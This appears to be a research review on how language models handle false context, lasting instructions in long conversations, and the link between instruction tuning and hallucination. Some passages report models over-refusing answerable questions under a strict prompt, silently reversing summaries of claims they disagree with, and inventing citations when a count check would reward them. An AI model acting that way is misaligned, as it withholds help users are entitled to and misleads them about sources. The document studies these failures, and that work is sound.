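*PHRBENCH* (2026) does compare true and false context, but the researchers wrote the false statements themselves. For each of 460 questions from chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, they made one version with a true statement added and several with a false one. None of the additions gave away the answer. They gave the questions to 18 models and sampled ten replies to each prompt.

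Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with a false addition than with a true one. Because the versions differed in a controlled way, this shows that a false statement in the context can cause wrong answers. The loss was largest for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, whose accuracy fell from 61.6 to 44.7 percent.

*PHRBENCH* concludes that stronger models are more vulnerable, but they also have more correct answers to lose. Qwen2.5's accuracy loss doubled from 4 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8 points at 72 billion, but hardly changed as a share of its accuracy with true additions, going from 16 to 15 percent. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, however, the larger models lost a greater share.

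The effect also depended on the kind of falsehood. Models kept about 98 percent of their accuracy when the added text contained outdated scientific theories. The most harmful additions misstated the conditions of the task. A model given contradictory versions of a problem may solve the wrong one, which is different from relying on a false fact about the world.

It is also uncertain whether a model's own errors have the same effect as planted ones. Both become tokens in the context, so a similar effect is plausible. But a model may give a user's statement more or less weight than its own earlier sentence. For example, the support assistant might build on a deadline it invented in its own reply but question the same deadline in a customer's message.

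The researchers also classified how each reply dealt with the false statement. GPT-5.2 accepted it in 41 percent of replies, worked around it in 55 percent and explicitly corrected it in only 4 percent. Larger models within a family corrected it more often. Qwen3-235B had the highest correction rate of any model, at 39 percent, but still lost 10.8 points of accuracy. This was partly because it accepted the false statement in another 33 percent of replies and partly because correcting the statement did not always lead to the right answer.

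## What long contexts do to instruction following

When a support assistant with a limit of three bullets writes five at turn 40, it may have failed to find the limit in the long conversation. Or it may be able to quote the limit when asked but still write five bullets. Better search through the context could fix only the first problem.

### Restating a rule and following it

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested for both problems. They call the second one "state integrity collapse", where a model can still restate a rule but no longer applies it. In each test conversation, the user first sets one lasting rule, such as answering only in numbered lists of exactly three items. Several turns on related topics follow without repeating the rule. The user then makes a request that the model must fulfil while following the rule.

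The rules covered numbers, formats, personas, facts to remember and conditions, such as never recommending a product that costs over $50. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 125 tests per model. Whenever a reply failed, they asked the model to list its active instructions. They did this at the same point in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question could not remind the model of the rule before the scored reply.

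| Model | Successful replies | Failures | Failures where the model could restate the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 47 | 43 |
| All | 91.0% | 79 | 70 |

The models could restate the rule in 89 percent of the failures. Gemini accounts for more than half of these, but without it the share is still 84 percent (27 of 32).

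These results show little effect of length. The average success rate was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Only Gemini clearly got worse, falling from 64 to 54 percent. The 54 percent figure looks wrong, because 25 pass-or-fail tests can only produce multiples of 4 percent.

### How far the recall test can be trusted

A reply in the main test also had to fulfil the user's latest request, so it could fail without breaking the rule. Zhu and Yuan scored the two requirements separately in a smaller check of 70 replies. Their figures imply that 30 replies failed overall but only 13 broke the rule, and that the model could restate the rule in only three of those 13 cases, nearly the reverse of the main result.

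The other ten cases all came from Gemini and Claude. In this check, Gemini restated the rule in none of its ten tests, although it had done so in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. Claude restated it once in ten tests but followed it six times. In one example, Claude ended its reply with a word count in brackets, as the rule required, but refused to state its instructions when asked. It could hardly have followed such an arbitrary rule without access to it. Asking a model for its instructions therefore partly measures whether it will reveal them.

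A third test gives clearer evidence. It left out Gemini, used only rules about numbers, formats and conditions, and scored replies only on whether they followed the rule. Each of six models took 12 tests at each turn measured, and the models followed the rule in 68 of 72 replies at turn 12, 69 at turn 30 and 65 at turn 50. In all seven violations at turn 50, the model could restate the rule.

So models sometimes break rules that they can quote. But five of the seven violations involved counting something in the reply, which models may do badly however short the context is. Turn 50 had only three more violations than turn 12, which could be due to chance. The study also didn't test the models at turn 1, so it can't show how many of these rules they would have broken immediately.

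The decline was larger in a separate pilot with 40 scenarios. Between turns 20 and 50, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 92.5 to 82.5 percent and Gemini's from 47.5 to 32.5 percent. Those scores again do not separate broken rules from failed tasks.

### Social pressure

The turns between the rule and the test increasingly encouraged the model to break the rule, though the user never tried to trick it into doing so. For example, after setting a limit of three bullet points, the user might ask for the pros and cons of each approach, which invites a longer answer. Zhu and Yuan describe this as naturalistic social pressure.

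Emotional messages seemed to have a similar effect. Claude had written in the formal style of a Victorian letter writer for eight turns. When the user then sent an emotionally charged message, Claude replied in casual modern English, with contractions that the rule forbade. Zhu and Yuan report the same pattern in 71 percent of the persona failures they sampled.

This does not establish that emotional pressure causes failures, because they never compared conversations with and without it. Models may also have kept their personas after many other emotional messages. And because pressure increases with the number of turns, an apparent effect of length could be an effect of pressure. A tester could separate the two effects for the support assistant by having an angry customer and a calm one ask the same question, both at turn 2 and at turn 40.

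### Constraints over 50 turns

SEQUOR tests compliance over time on a larger scale, but doesn't include a recall question. Canaverde and colleagues simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which users with different jobs and interests ask about their daily activities. They tested 11 models, ten of them open-weight, and counted a reply as successful only if it met every constraint in force at that turn.

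With one constraint set at the start, average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last. With three set at the start, it fell by 38 percent. When the conversation began with one constraint and the user added two more over time, average accuracy fell by 63 percent. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, fell by up to 12, 25 and 40 percent in these three conditions, respectively.

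The fall of 63 percent reflects the number of constraints as well as the length of the conversation. A reply had to meet one constraint at turn 1 but three at turn 50, and meeting three is harder at any point in a conversation. In a fairer comparison, with all three constraints in force, models did worse if the user had added them gradually than if they had been there from the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones.

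Some models may not have received the earliest constraints, because software dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. This can't explain the 27 percent drop in accuracy in another condition, where the user added or replaced constraints at random and every active constraint came from roughly the last 15 turns.

In the most informative condition, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Average accuracy returned to about its turn 1 level after each replacement, even one at turn 41. Models can therefore follow a new constraint about as well in a long conversation as in a short one. Accuracy seems to depend on how much has happened since the user stated the constraint. It also tended to fall faster after each replacement than after the first turn, perhaps because the conversation now contained replies written under a different constraint.

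### Constraints within one long answer

An instruction can also end up far back in the context when a model writes a single long reply. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for texts of up to 500 sections and set special requirements for some sections. A section might have to start with a certain letter, contain a keyword and cover a given theme. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had such requirements, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

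Many of the later sections were probably never written, so this may not be evidence that models forget the requirements for them. In a simpler task, a story in 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven sections on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Every model failed to complete tasks with more than 50 sections. Some stopped early, and others jumped from an early section to the last one. A model that stops at section seven has broken the instruction to write 100, but we can't tell from its reply whether it would have remembered the keyword for section 80.

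A model that stops early is sometimes able to continue. He et al. changed how the software picked Qwen2.5-7B's tokens so that the model could not end its reply before the last section and moved on to the next heading once a section was long enough. On the 100-section task, which had a target of about 20,000 words, its average output rose from 445 to 15,651 words. This test did not include the special requirements, so it shows only that the model could keep writing. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

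### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a related problem, in which the model has to combine information from several messages. They split each of 600 complete instructions into parts. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before learning about the melting will say three hours, and must then change its answer to five hours to be correct.

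Researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarisation, with ten runs per instruction. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instruction arrived over several turns than when it arrived all at once. When models received the same parts as a list in one message, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so splitting or rewording the instruction accounted for little of the loss.

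Laban and Hayashi compared each model's good and bad runs to separate lost ability from increased variability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores for an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. In the multi-turn conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by an average of about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

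These measures can make the loss of ability look small. On the four of six tasks that were pass-or-fail, if a model passes all ten runs in one setting and only three in another, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability goes from 0 to 100. The results show that models can often still complete the task in a conversation, but are much less likely to do so for an average user.

Lowering the temperature to 0 did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it received the complete instruction, but about 30 points in conversation. Outputs can still vary slightly at this temperature, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

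Length also probably doesn't explain most of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause it. Laban and Hayashi instead point to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying too much on their earlier answers.

### Newer models and other explanations

Newer models still have this problem, though perhaps less severely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward and found an accuracy loss of 33 percent, compared with 39 percent before. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent in Python programming.

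Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same approach with five models. Scores fell by between 13.7 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B) on a 100-point scale. Grok 4.5 scored highest when given complete instructions in a single turn, but it lost 16.4 points, more than Luna.

The loss also occurs when models can look up documents. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models with seven retrieval systems on questions that require several facts. When the clues arrived one at a time, answer quality fell by 11.7 percent on average and unreliability rose by 47 percent. For some systems, much of the loss came from turning the original question into conversational clues, which made the right documents harder to find. Other systems found the evidence, but the model failed to combine it into a correct answer.

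*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models do worse in such conversations because they misunderstand what users mean, not because they lack ability. Its remedy, a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, reduced the loss. This doesn't rule out Laban and Hayashi's explanation, because a model may make assumptions when a request is unclear and then stick to them after the user has supplied the missing details.

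Training can also help. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models for answering correctly and for abstaining when they did not yet have enough information. It reports an improvement from 62.6 to 75.1 percent on the multi-turn tests, which supports the idea that answering too early is part of the problem.

### The 200-turn conversation

The main evidence against degradation comes from *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. The models had to remember 12 facts and rules, including a project's codename and an instruction never to reveal a secret key, throughout a long conversation containing distracting text. GPT-4o kept to all 12 for 142 turns, at which point the researchers stopped for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model did so for 200. When the user tried to change the codename, GPT-4o pointed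 out the original one and asked for clarification.

The same two models did badly on much shorter tasks. GPT-4o listed five challenges in aligning AI with human values when asked for at least eight. It also left out two of five required topics in an answer about quantum mechanics. A long context can't explain these omissions, since each answer was a response to a single prompt.

Both results rest on very few tests. The researchers report one long conversation per model and no repeated runs, and they used only three prompts to test for omissions. They also assumed, without checking, that the whole conversation would fit in DeepSeek's context window.

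The two experiments measured different things. The long conversation mainly tested recall, and each turn prompted the models to restate the facts and rules, so there was probably always a recent copy in the context. Some rules were also easy to follow. For example, a model can avoid revealing a secret key by never mentioning it. The results fit those of Zhu and Yuan in that good recall does not guarantee that a reply will meet every requirement. They provide little evidence about whether models would still follow a rule on the format of replies after 200 turns without a reminder.

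### Three possible causes and what a reminder does

One proposed cause is that attention to the system prompt decays as the conversation grows. He and colleagues observed something similar within a single answer. They gave two small Qwen models a diary task with 40 sections, and the models' attention to the requirements rose each time they began a new section. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this attention fell to almost zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the model began to repeat itself. In the 7-billion-parameter model, attention spiked unusually high just before the model skipped to the final section. He and colleagues treat this as a correlation, and falling attention could be a cause or a result of the failure. The finding also concerns one long reply, not attention to a system prompt over many turns.

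If attention to a rule does decay, how much a reminder helps depends on the cause. If irrelevant text has diluted the rule's attention weight to 0.03, a second copy with the same matching score would raise the combined weight to only about 0.06. But if models favour recent text, a new copy at the end could get a much higher score than the original. SEQUOR's results fit the recency explanation better, because models followed a new constraint at turn 41 about as well as at turn 1, despite all the text before it.

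Another proposed cause is competition from later text. A customer who asks the support assistant for more detail hasn't cancelled the three-bullet limit, but the request favours a longer reply. Repeating the limit makes clear that it still applies. But the reminder has to be up to date. Zhu and Yuan also tested cases in which the user had changed or withdrawn a rule. Models wrongly followed the old rule in one of 35 cases without a reminder, and in 26 when software inserted a reminder of the old rule.

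Withdrawn instructions can interfere even when the model has been told the current ones. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conversations in which users revise their requests. The models produced fully correct solutions less often than when they received the final request in a single turn. A correct summary of what the user now wanted helped, but did not restore single-turn performance. Trouble working out the current instructions therefore explains only part of the loss.

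The third proposed cause is that models imitate their own earlier mistakes. Once the conversation contains several five-bullet replies from the support assistant, a model trained to continue text may follow the pattern. A reminder repeats the rule but leaves those replies in the context.

An experiment by Laban and Hayashi shows how much an earlier conversation can interfere with a reminder. They added a final message that restated every part of the instruction. The table gives average scores on four tasks:

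| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All parts in one message, no earlier conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Parts spread over several turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Same, with all parts restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Same, with all earlier parts restated at every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. The rest can't be due to missing or distant information, because the last message contained everything the models needed, so something earlier in the conversation still lowered their scores. The models' own wrong answers are an obvious possible cause, but the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the user's earlier messages. Handa and Azad found that restating earlier clues nearly closed the gap for some retrieval systems, perhaps because it also gave those systems a better query.

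Li and colleagues tested the influence of a model's own replies more directly. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged." and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calling software functions and fell by 13.3 points for programming, where earlier drafts may have contained useful work. Across the pass-or-fail tasks, replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

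In a smaller sample, replacing the replies with neutral filler of about the same length had almost the same effect as replacing them with the single word, so the benefit did not come simply from shortening the conversation. This shows that a model's earlier replies can improve or worsen its later ones. But the tasks involved gathering information over several turns, not following a lasting rule, so the results don't show that one broken rule leads to another.

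Reminders helped with lasting rules in Zhu and Yuan's study. After a failure, restating the rule led to full recovery in 53 percent of Gemini's cases and 71 percent of GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4 had only seven cases. Restating the rule before every turn recovered an average of 62 percent of the lost performance. Gemini's success rate at turn 12 rose from 54 to 78 percent when software also turned the rule into a checkable condition and allowed up to two retries.

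Most of the failures in that study involved rules the model could already restate, so when a reminder works, it may be giving the rule more influence over the next reply rather than restoring something the model forgot. When a reminder fails, the model may be imitating its earlier replies, or it may be bad at counting. To test for imitation in the support assistant, a tester could cut the earlier five-bullet replies to three bullets and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. If the next reply then has three bullets, the earlier lapses were probably part of the cause, and an operator would do better to correct or remove them than to keep repeating the limit.

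## How instruction following and hallucination affect each other

An operator can try to stop a support assistant from inventing refund deadlines by training it further or by adding a rule to its prompt. Either step may change how well the assistant follows other instructions. Training a model to follow instructions can also change how often it hallucinates.

### Early evidence of a conflict in training

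In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained the early model LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then trained it on general instructions without passages. GPT-4's rating of its replies to open-ended requests rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but the faithfulness of its summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. They also did the reverse, training Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations, to work from passages. It became more faithful, but its instruction-following rating fell by 38 percent.

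Changes in length explain only part of this. LLaMA's replies became longer, which left more room for unsupported claims, but its short replies also became less faithful. Vicuna's replies became shorter, and its rating still fell by 22 percent on replies that stayed about the same length.

This study uses "instruction following" in an unusual sense, to mean the quality of replies to open-ended requests rather than whether they meet particular constraints. The passage tasks explicitly told the model not to add new information, so an unfaithful answer also broke an instruction. LLaMA got better at answering general requests but worse at following the instruction not to add information.

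Some of the conflict may also be ordinary forgetting, since a model that learns one task and then another often loses some of its skill at the first. A comparison of different ways to train Vicuna supports this:

| Further training | Faithfulness of summaries and full-sentence answers | Instruction-following rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Passage tasks only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Passage tasks mixed with general instructions | 0.80 | 0.75 |
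| Mixed, then RESET | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Mixing the two kinds of examples removed most of the conflict. RESET, the method Wu and colleagues propose, reduced it further. In RESET, the model trained on the mix writes several answers to each prompt at different sampling settings, automatic judges score them, and the best answers become new training examples. The last row shows a version that used only 2,000 such examples. The scores used to select the examples were similar to those used to measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that the judges score highly. However, it also improved on datasets not used in training.

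### What counts as faithfulness

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compared seven fine-tuned models, most of them tuned on instructions, with their base models. Faithfulness scores rose for five of the seven, by up to 5.3 points. Factuality scores rose for four and fell for three. Hong and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which models get better at sticking to their instructions or input but not reliably better at stating facts.

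Part of this result comes from the choice of tests. Two of the nine faithfulness tests, IFEval and MemoTrap, measure instruction following. MemoTrap asks models to complete text without falling back on memorised phrases. Hong and colleagues attribute Mistral 7B's gain in faithfulness mainly to instruction following and summarisation, so their result partly shows that instruction tuning improves instruction following. The summarisation score is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because it is based on word overlap with a reference summary rather than on whether the source supports the summary.

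Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Context-DPO* that both abilities improved together. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They edited passages to contain false facts, then paired a preferred reply that followed the passage with a rejected reply that gave the true fact from memory. On questions about a single fact, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 24 to 74 percent for Qwen2-7B and from 62 to 92 percent for Llama 2 7B.

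On a separate test of instruction following, Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose from 61 to 74 percent when the prompt included one worked example. But this test requires the model to accept altered facts, which is nearly the same skill as believing an altered passage. It has no length limits or required formats, so the result doesn't show that training for faithfulness would help an assistant keep to a limit of three bullet points. The training did little harm to the models' ability to answer from memory. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, changed by about two points at most.

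### Training on facts the model doesn't know

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) explains that instruction tuning might encourage hallucination because the training examples may contain facts the model hasn't already learned. The model then learns to produce confident details whether or not it has the knowledge to support them.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 3,468 human-written replies, either unchanged or without the claims that the base model couldn't recall. They tested recall by having another model write five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim stayed if at least two questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradictory one. About 79 percent of the claims that required knowledge passed.

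They then asked both versions for biographies of 500 people:

| | Original replies | Only claims the model could recall |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Unsupported claims (calculated) | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |

The filtered training removed about 7,000 unsupported claims, but also 2,500 supported ones. The model refused half of the requests. A refusal is the right response unless the model could have written an accurate biography, in which case it is an instruction-following failure. Becker and colleagues found that nearly all of the refusals were for subjects that the ordinarily trained model hallucinated about, although on another test the filtered model also refused some questions about well-known subjects. Its general abilities were largely intact.

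*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) presents a remedy that does not depend on refusals, using self-distillation to limit how far fine-tuning shifts a model's output probabilities. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way on 15,000 instructions forgot fewer facts than with ordinary fine-tuning and scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models respond to instructions.

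Instruction tuning does not always increase hallucination. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on TruthfulQA and on FaithDial, a test of faithfulness in dialogue. The tuned versions hallucinated less according to the more reliable measures. The conflict between learning to follow instructions and avoiding hallucination therefore seems to depend on the training examples and method, rather than being unavoidable.

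Some training makes models both worse at following instructions and more likely to hallucinate. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim. Models tended to agree with the claim in one document and disagree with the claim in the other. All 22 models tested were less likely to write a faithful summary of the document whose claim models tended to disagree with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

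For Tülu 3 70B, this gap grew from 4.2 points after supervised instruction tuning to 31.2 points after DPO. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6 to 47 percent. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data penalised faithful summaries of objectionable claims. A summary that reports the opposite of its source breaks the instruction to summarise and is a faithfulness error under most definitions, though they distinguish this behaviour from hallucination because the model alters existing content instead of inventing something new.

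### Wrong answers when the right one was probable

Instruction tuning may also affect hallucination by making models commit more firmly to their answers, whether right or wrong. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked nine instruction-tuned models and their base versions 3,000 short factual questions. For each question, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the possible first tokens of accepted names for the right answer.

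In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three tokens that could start this answer, "Saint", "C" and "St", have probabilities of 0.244, 0.131 and 0.115, about 0.49 in total. "Mos", which starts a wrong answer, has a probability of 0.312. Greedy decoding chooses "Mos" because it is the most likely single token, even though the correct answer is more likely overall.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer's total was at least 0.2. These failures made up 16 percent of wrong answers in the smallest instruction-tuned models and 47 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures, which rose from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest.

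These figures probably overstate how often a model nearly gave the right answer. In about 80 percent of commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer but the rest did not, as when a model answers "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model favoured Smith. The other commitment failures, where the first token was wrong, account for only 3 to 10 percent of all wrong answers.

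The scoring also raises doubts. An answer is supposed to count as wrong only if it doesn't contain an accepted name, yet one example of a wrong answer is "George Washington Carver", which contains the accepted name "George Washington". For long answers, the main text reports an average probability of 0.77 for the right answer at the point where the model gives a wrong one, but an appendix describes this probability as close to zero.

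### Do helpfulness and confident error share a source?

Yeom and colleagues conclude that the same disposition produces both helpfulness and confident hallucination, and that instruction tuning strengthens it. Their best evidence comes from cases where the first token was wrong. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, that token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it stayed at about 0.3.

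Commitment failures themselves are not specific to instruction tuning, however. The table shows their share of wrong answers, along with each model's accuracy:

| Model | Commitment failures, base | Commitment failures, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18% | 16% | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 28% | 26.8% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 33% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
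| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 47% | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42% | 41% | 34.3% | 36.4% |

The share also rises with size in the Llama base models, and it is almost the same in the two versions of Qwen2.5 72B. (The smaller Qwen base models usually begin with a line break, so their first token is a poor guide to their answer.) Instruction tuning seems to make some wrong answers more confident, but it isn't the main reason models fail to give answers to which they assigned substantial probability.

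The study also doesn't measure helpfulness or compliance with constraints, so it can't show that these have the same cause as confident errors. A direct test would vary how strongly training concentrates probability on one answer and check whether compliance and confident errors rise and fall together.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a test in *The Alignment Paradox*. They first put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and counted the confident wrong answers, meaning those whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. Its confident correct answers also rose, from 1,885 to 5,140, so the tuned model was more confident overall. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 2.6 to 25.6 percent, which makes the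 tuned model's confidence a much worse guide to accuracy.

The researchers then modified DPO to limit how far it could widen the gap between preferred and rejected replies. In Mistral 7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35 percent compared with ordinary DPO, while scores on general reasoning tests held up. Those tests don't measure instruction following, so the change may also have made the model less compliant.

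These confident errors are mostly different from the commitment failures that begin with a wrong token. If a wrong first token has a probability above 0.8, the right answer has less than 0.2, which is too low for the error to count as a commitment failure.

### Telling a model not to make things up

An operator who can't retrain a model can add an instruction not to make things up to its prompt. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested such an instruction on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* to between 10 and 100 percent of each model's maximum input length and inserted invented facts into it. The maximum ranged from 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek to a million for Gemini. They then gave the models 30-question quizzes, with some questions about stated facts, some that required an inference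 and some that the text did not answer.

The standard prompt instructed the models that if the story did not state an answer, they should give the most logical one they could clearly infer. The stricter prompt added that they should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story neither stated nor implied the answer, and it ended with "Don't make it up." Because the standard prompt didn't offer this option, some of the invented answers may have resulted from attempts to follow that prompt.

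At full length, the stricter prompt reduced GPT-5 mini's fabrications but increased its errors overall. For 100 questions of each kind, its scores correspond to the following numbers of wrong answers:

| Questions | Standard prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 about stated facts | 11 | 28 |
| 100 that require an inference | 12 | 32 |
| 100 that the text doesn't answer | 27 | 10 |
| All 300 | 50 | 70 |

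The prompt prevented 17 fabrications but added 37 errors on questions the model could have answered. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute these errors to the model refusing to give facts that were present, and call the loss a "safety tax". Each of these refusals is also an instruction-following failure, because the prompt told the model to say "not mentioned" only when the information was missing.

Whether the prompt is worth using depends on the questions. In this example, it adds an average of 18.5 errors per 100 answerable questions and prevents 17 per 100 unanswerable ones. If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, total errors fall only when

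17u > 18.5(1 − u),

which means that u must be greater than about 52 percent. Averaged over all the lengths tested, the prompt added only 4.9 errors per 100 answerable questions and prevented 15.7 per 100 unanswerable ones, so the threshold falls to about 24 percent. The rule was therefore much more costly when the context was full.

An operator may also consider an invented deadline worse than an unnecessary "not mentioned". With the mix of questions in the table, the stricter prompt is worth using if one fabrication does more than about 2.2 times (37/17) as much harm as one of the errors it adds.

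The other three models showed little or no safety tax. At full length, their scores on stated facts fell by one or two points, and their scores on unanswerable questions changed by −1 to +3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 still invented answers to 23 percent of the unanswerable questions when told not to. An instruction not to invent answers can make one model refuse too much and have almost no effect on another.

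### When facts are clustered in the middle

In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili used only the longest contexts and spread ten facts through the text in nine patterns, some evenly spaced and others clustered near the beginning, the middle or both ends. When the facts followed a bell curve around the middle, GPT-5 mini answered 60 percent of the questions about stated facts with the standard prompt and none with the stricter one. Its score on unanswerable questions rose from 80 percent to 100 percent. A model that replied "not mentioned" to every question would also score 0 percent on stated facts and 100 percent on unanswerable questions.

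The prompt doesn't explain every failure. In another pattern with the facts clustered in the middle, GPT-5 mini found none of them with either prompt. Each combination of pattern and prompt also had only one quiz, which the model answered in a single reply, so one bad reply could produce a score of zero. The results therefore show that this kind of collapse can happen, but not how often.

### When obeying an instruction causes the fabrication

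A fabricated answer is also an instruction-following failure if it breaks a rule that the model could have followed, as the support assistant's invented 30-day deadline did. Without such a rule, the same answer would only be a hallucination. This distinction would disappear if every request were taken to imply "and tell the truth", because every hallucination would then be an instruction-following failure by definition.

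In other cases, the model fabricates because it follows an instruction. Suppose a user asks for exactly five citations on a narrow topic and only three relevant papers exist. The model might respond in one of these ways:

| Reply | Has five citations | Contains fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Three real papers and two invented ones | Yes | Yes |
| Three real papers and a note that there are no others | No | No |

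A program that only counts citations would pass the first reply and fail the second, so training on such a check would reward inventing citations, much as ordinary grading rewards guessing. If the user asked for five *real* citations, no reply could meet the whole request, and giving three would not be an instruction-following failure. If the user asked only for five citations, the first reply follows the literal request more closely, although hardly any user would want invented papers.

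The same thing can happen when a form has a required field for the refund deadline and the manual doesn't give one. A model told to rely on a supplied text can also say something false without inventing anything. In the tests Bi and colleagues used, a model that followed the edited passage repeated a falsehood, which is a factuality error but not a faithfulness error.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Training the assistant to follow instructions more closely may help if it invented a deadline against the rules, but could make things worse if it invented one to fill in a required field. A tester can check whether a demand for five citations causes the model to invent papers by changing it to "up to five" and rerunning the request many times. If the invented papers mostly disappear, the demand probably caused them, and the operator should change the request. If they remain,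 the model may be unable to tell which papers are real, and the operator would do better to check each citation against a database.

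## Whether one weakness lies behind all three

If one weakness caused all three failures, the models most affected by it should do worst on tests of all three. Across many models, benchmark scores on long documents and on instruction following rise and fall together, but hallucination rates follow them much less closely. Even a perfect correlation would not prove a shared cause, so evidence about how models work internally matters too.

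### A general factor in test scores

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many scores with a few hidden quantities, called factors. With a single factor, a model's score on a test, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

score = λg + e

The model's value on the factor, g, is the same for every test. The loading λ is how strongly a test depends on the factor, and e is everything specific to that test. The square of λ is the share of the variation in the test's scores due to the factor. If the specific parts of two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings.

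Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied this method to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. IFBench had a loading of 0.861 on this factor, and AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, had a loading of 0.875. By the formula, the two should correlate at about 0.75 (0.861 × 0.875), so a model that is good at one is usually good at the other.

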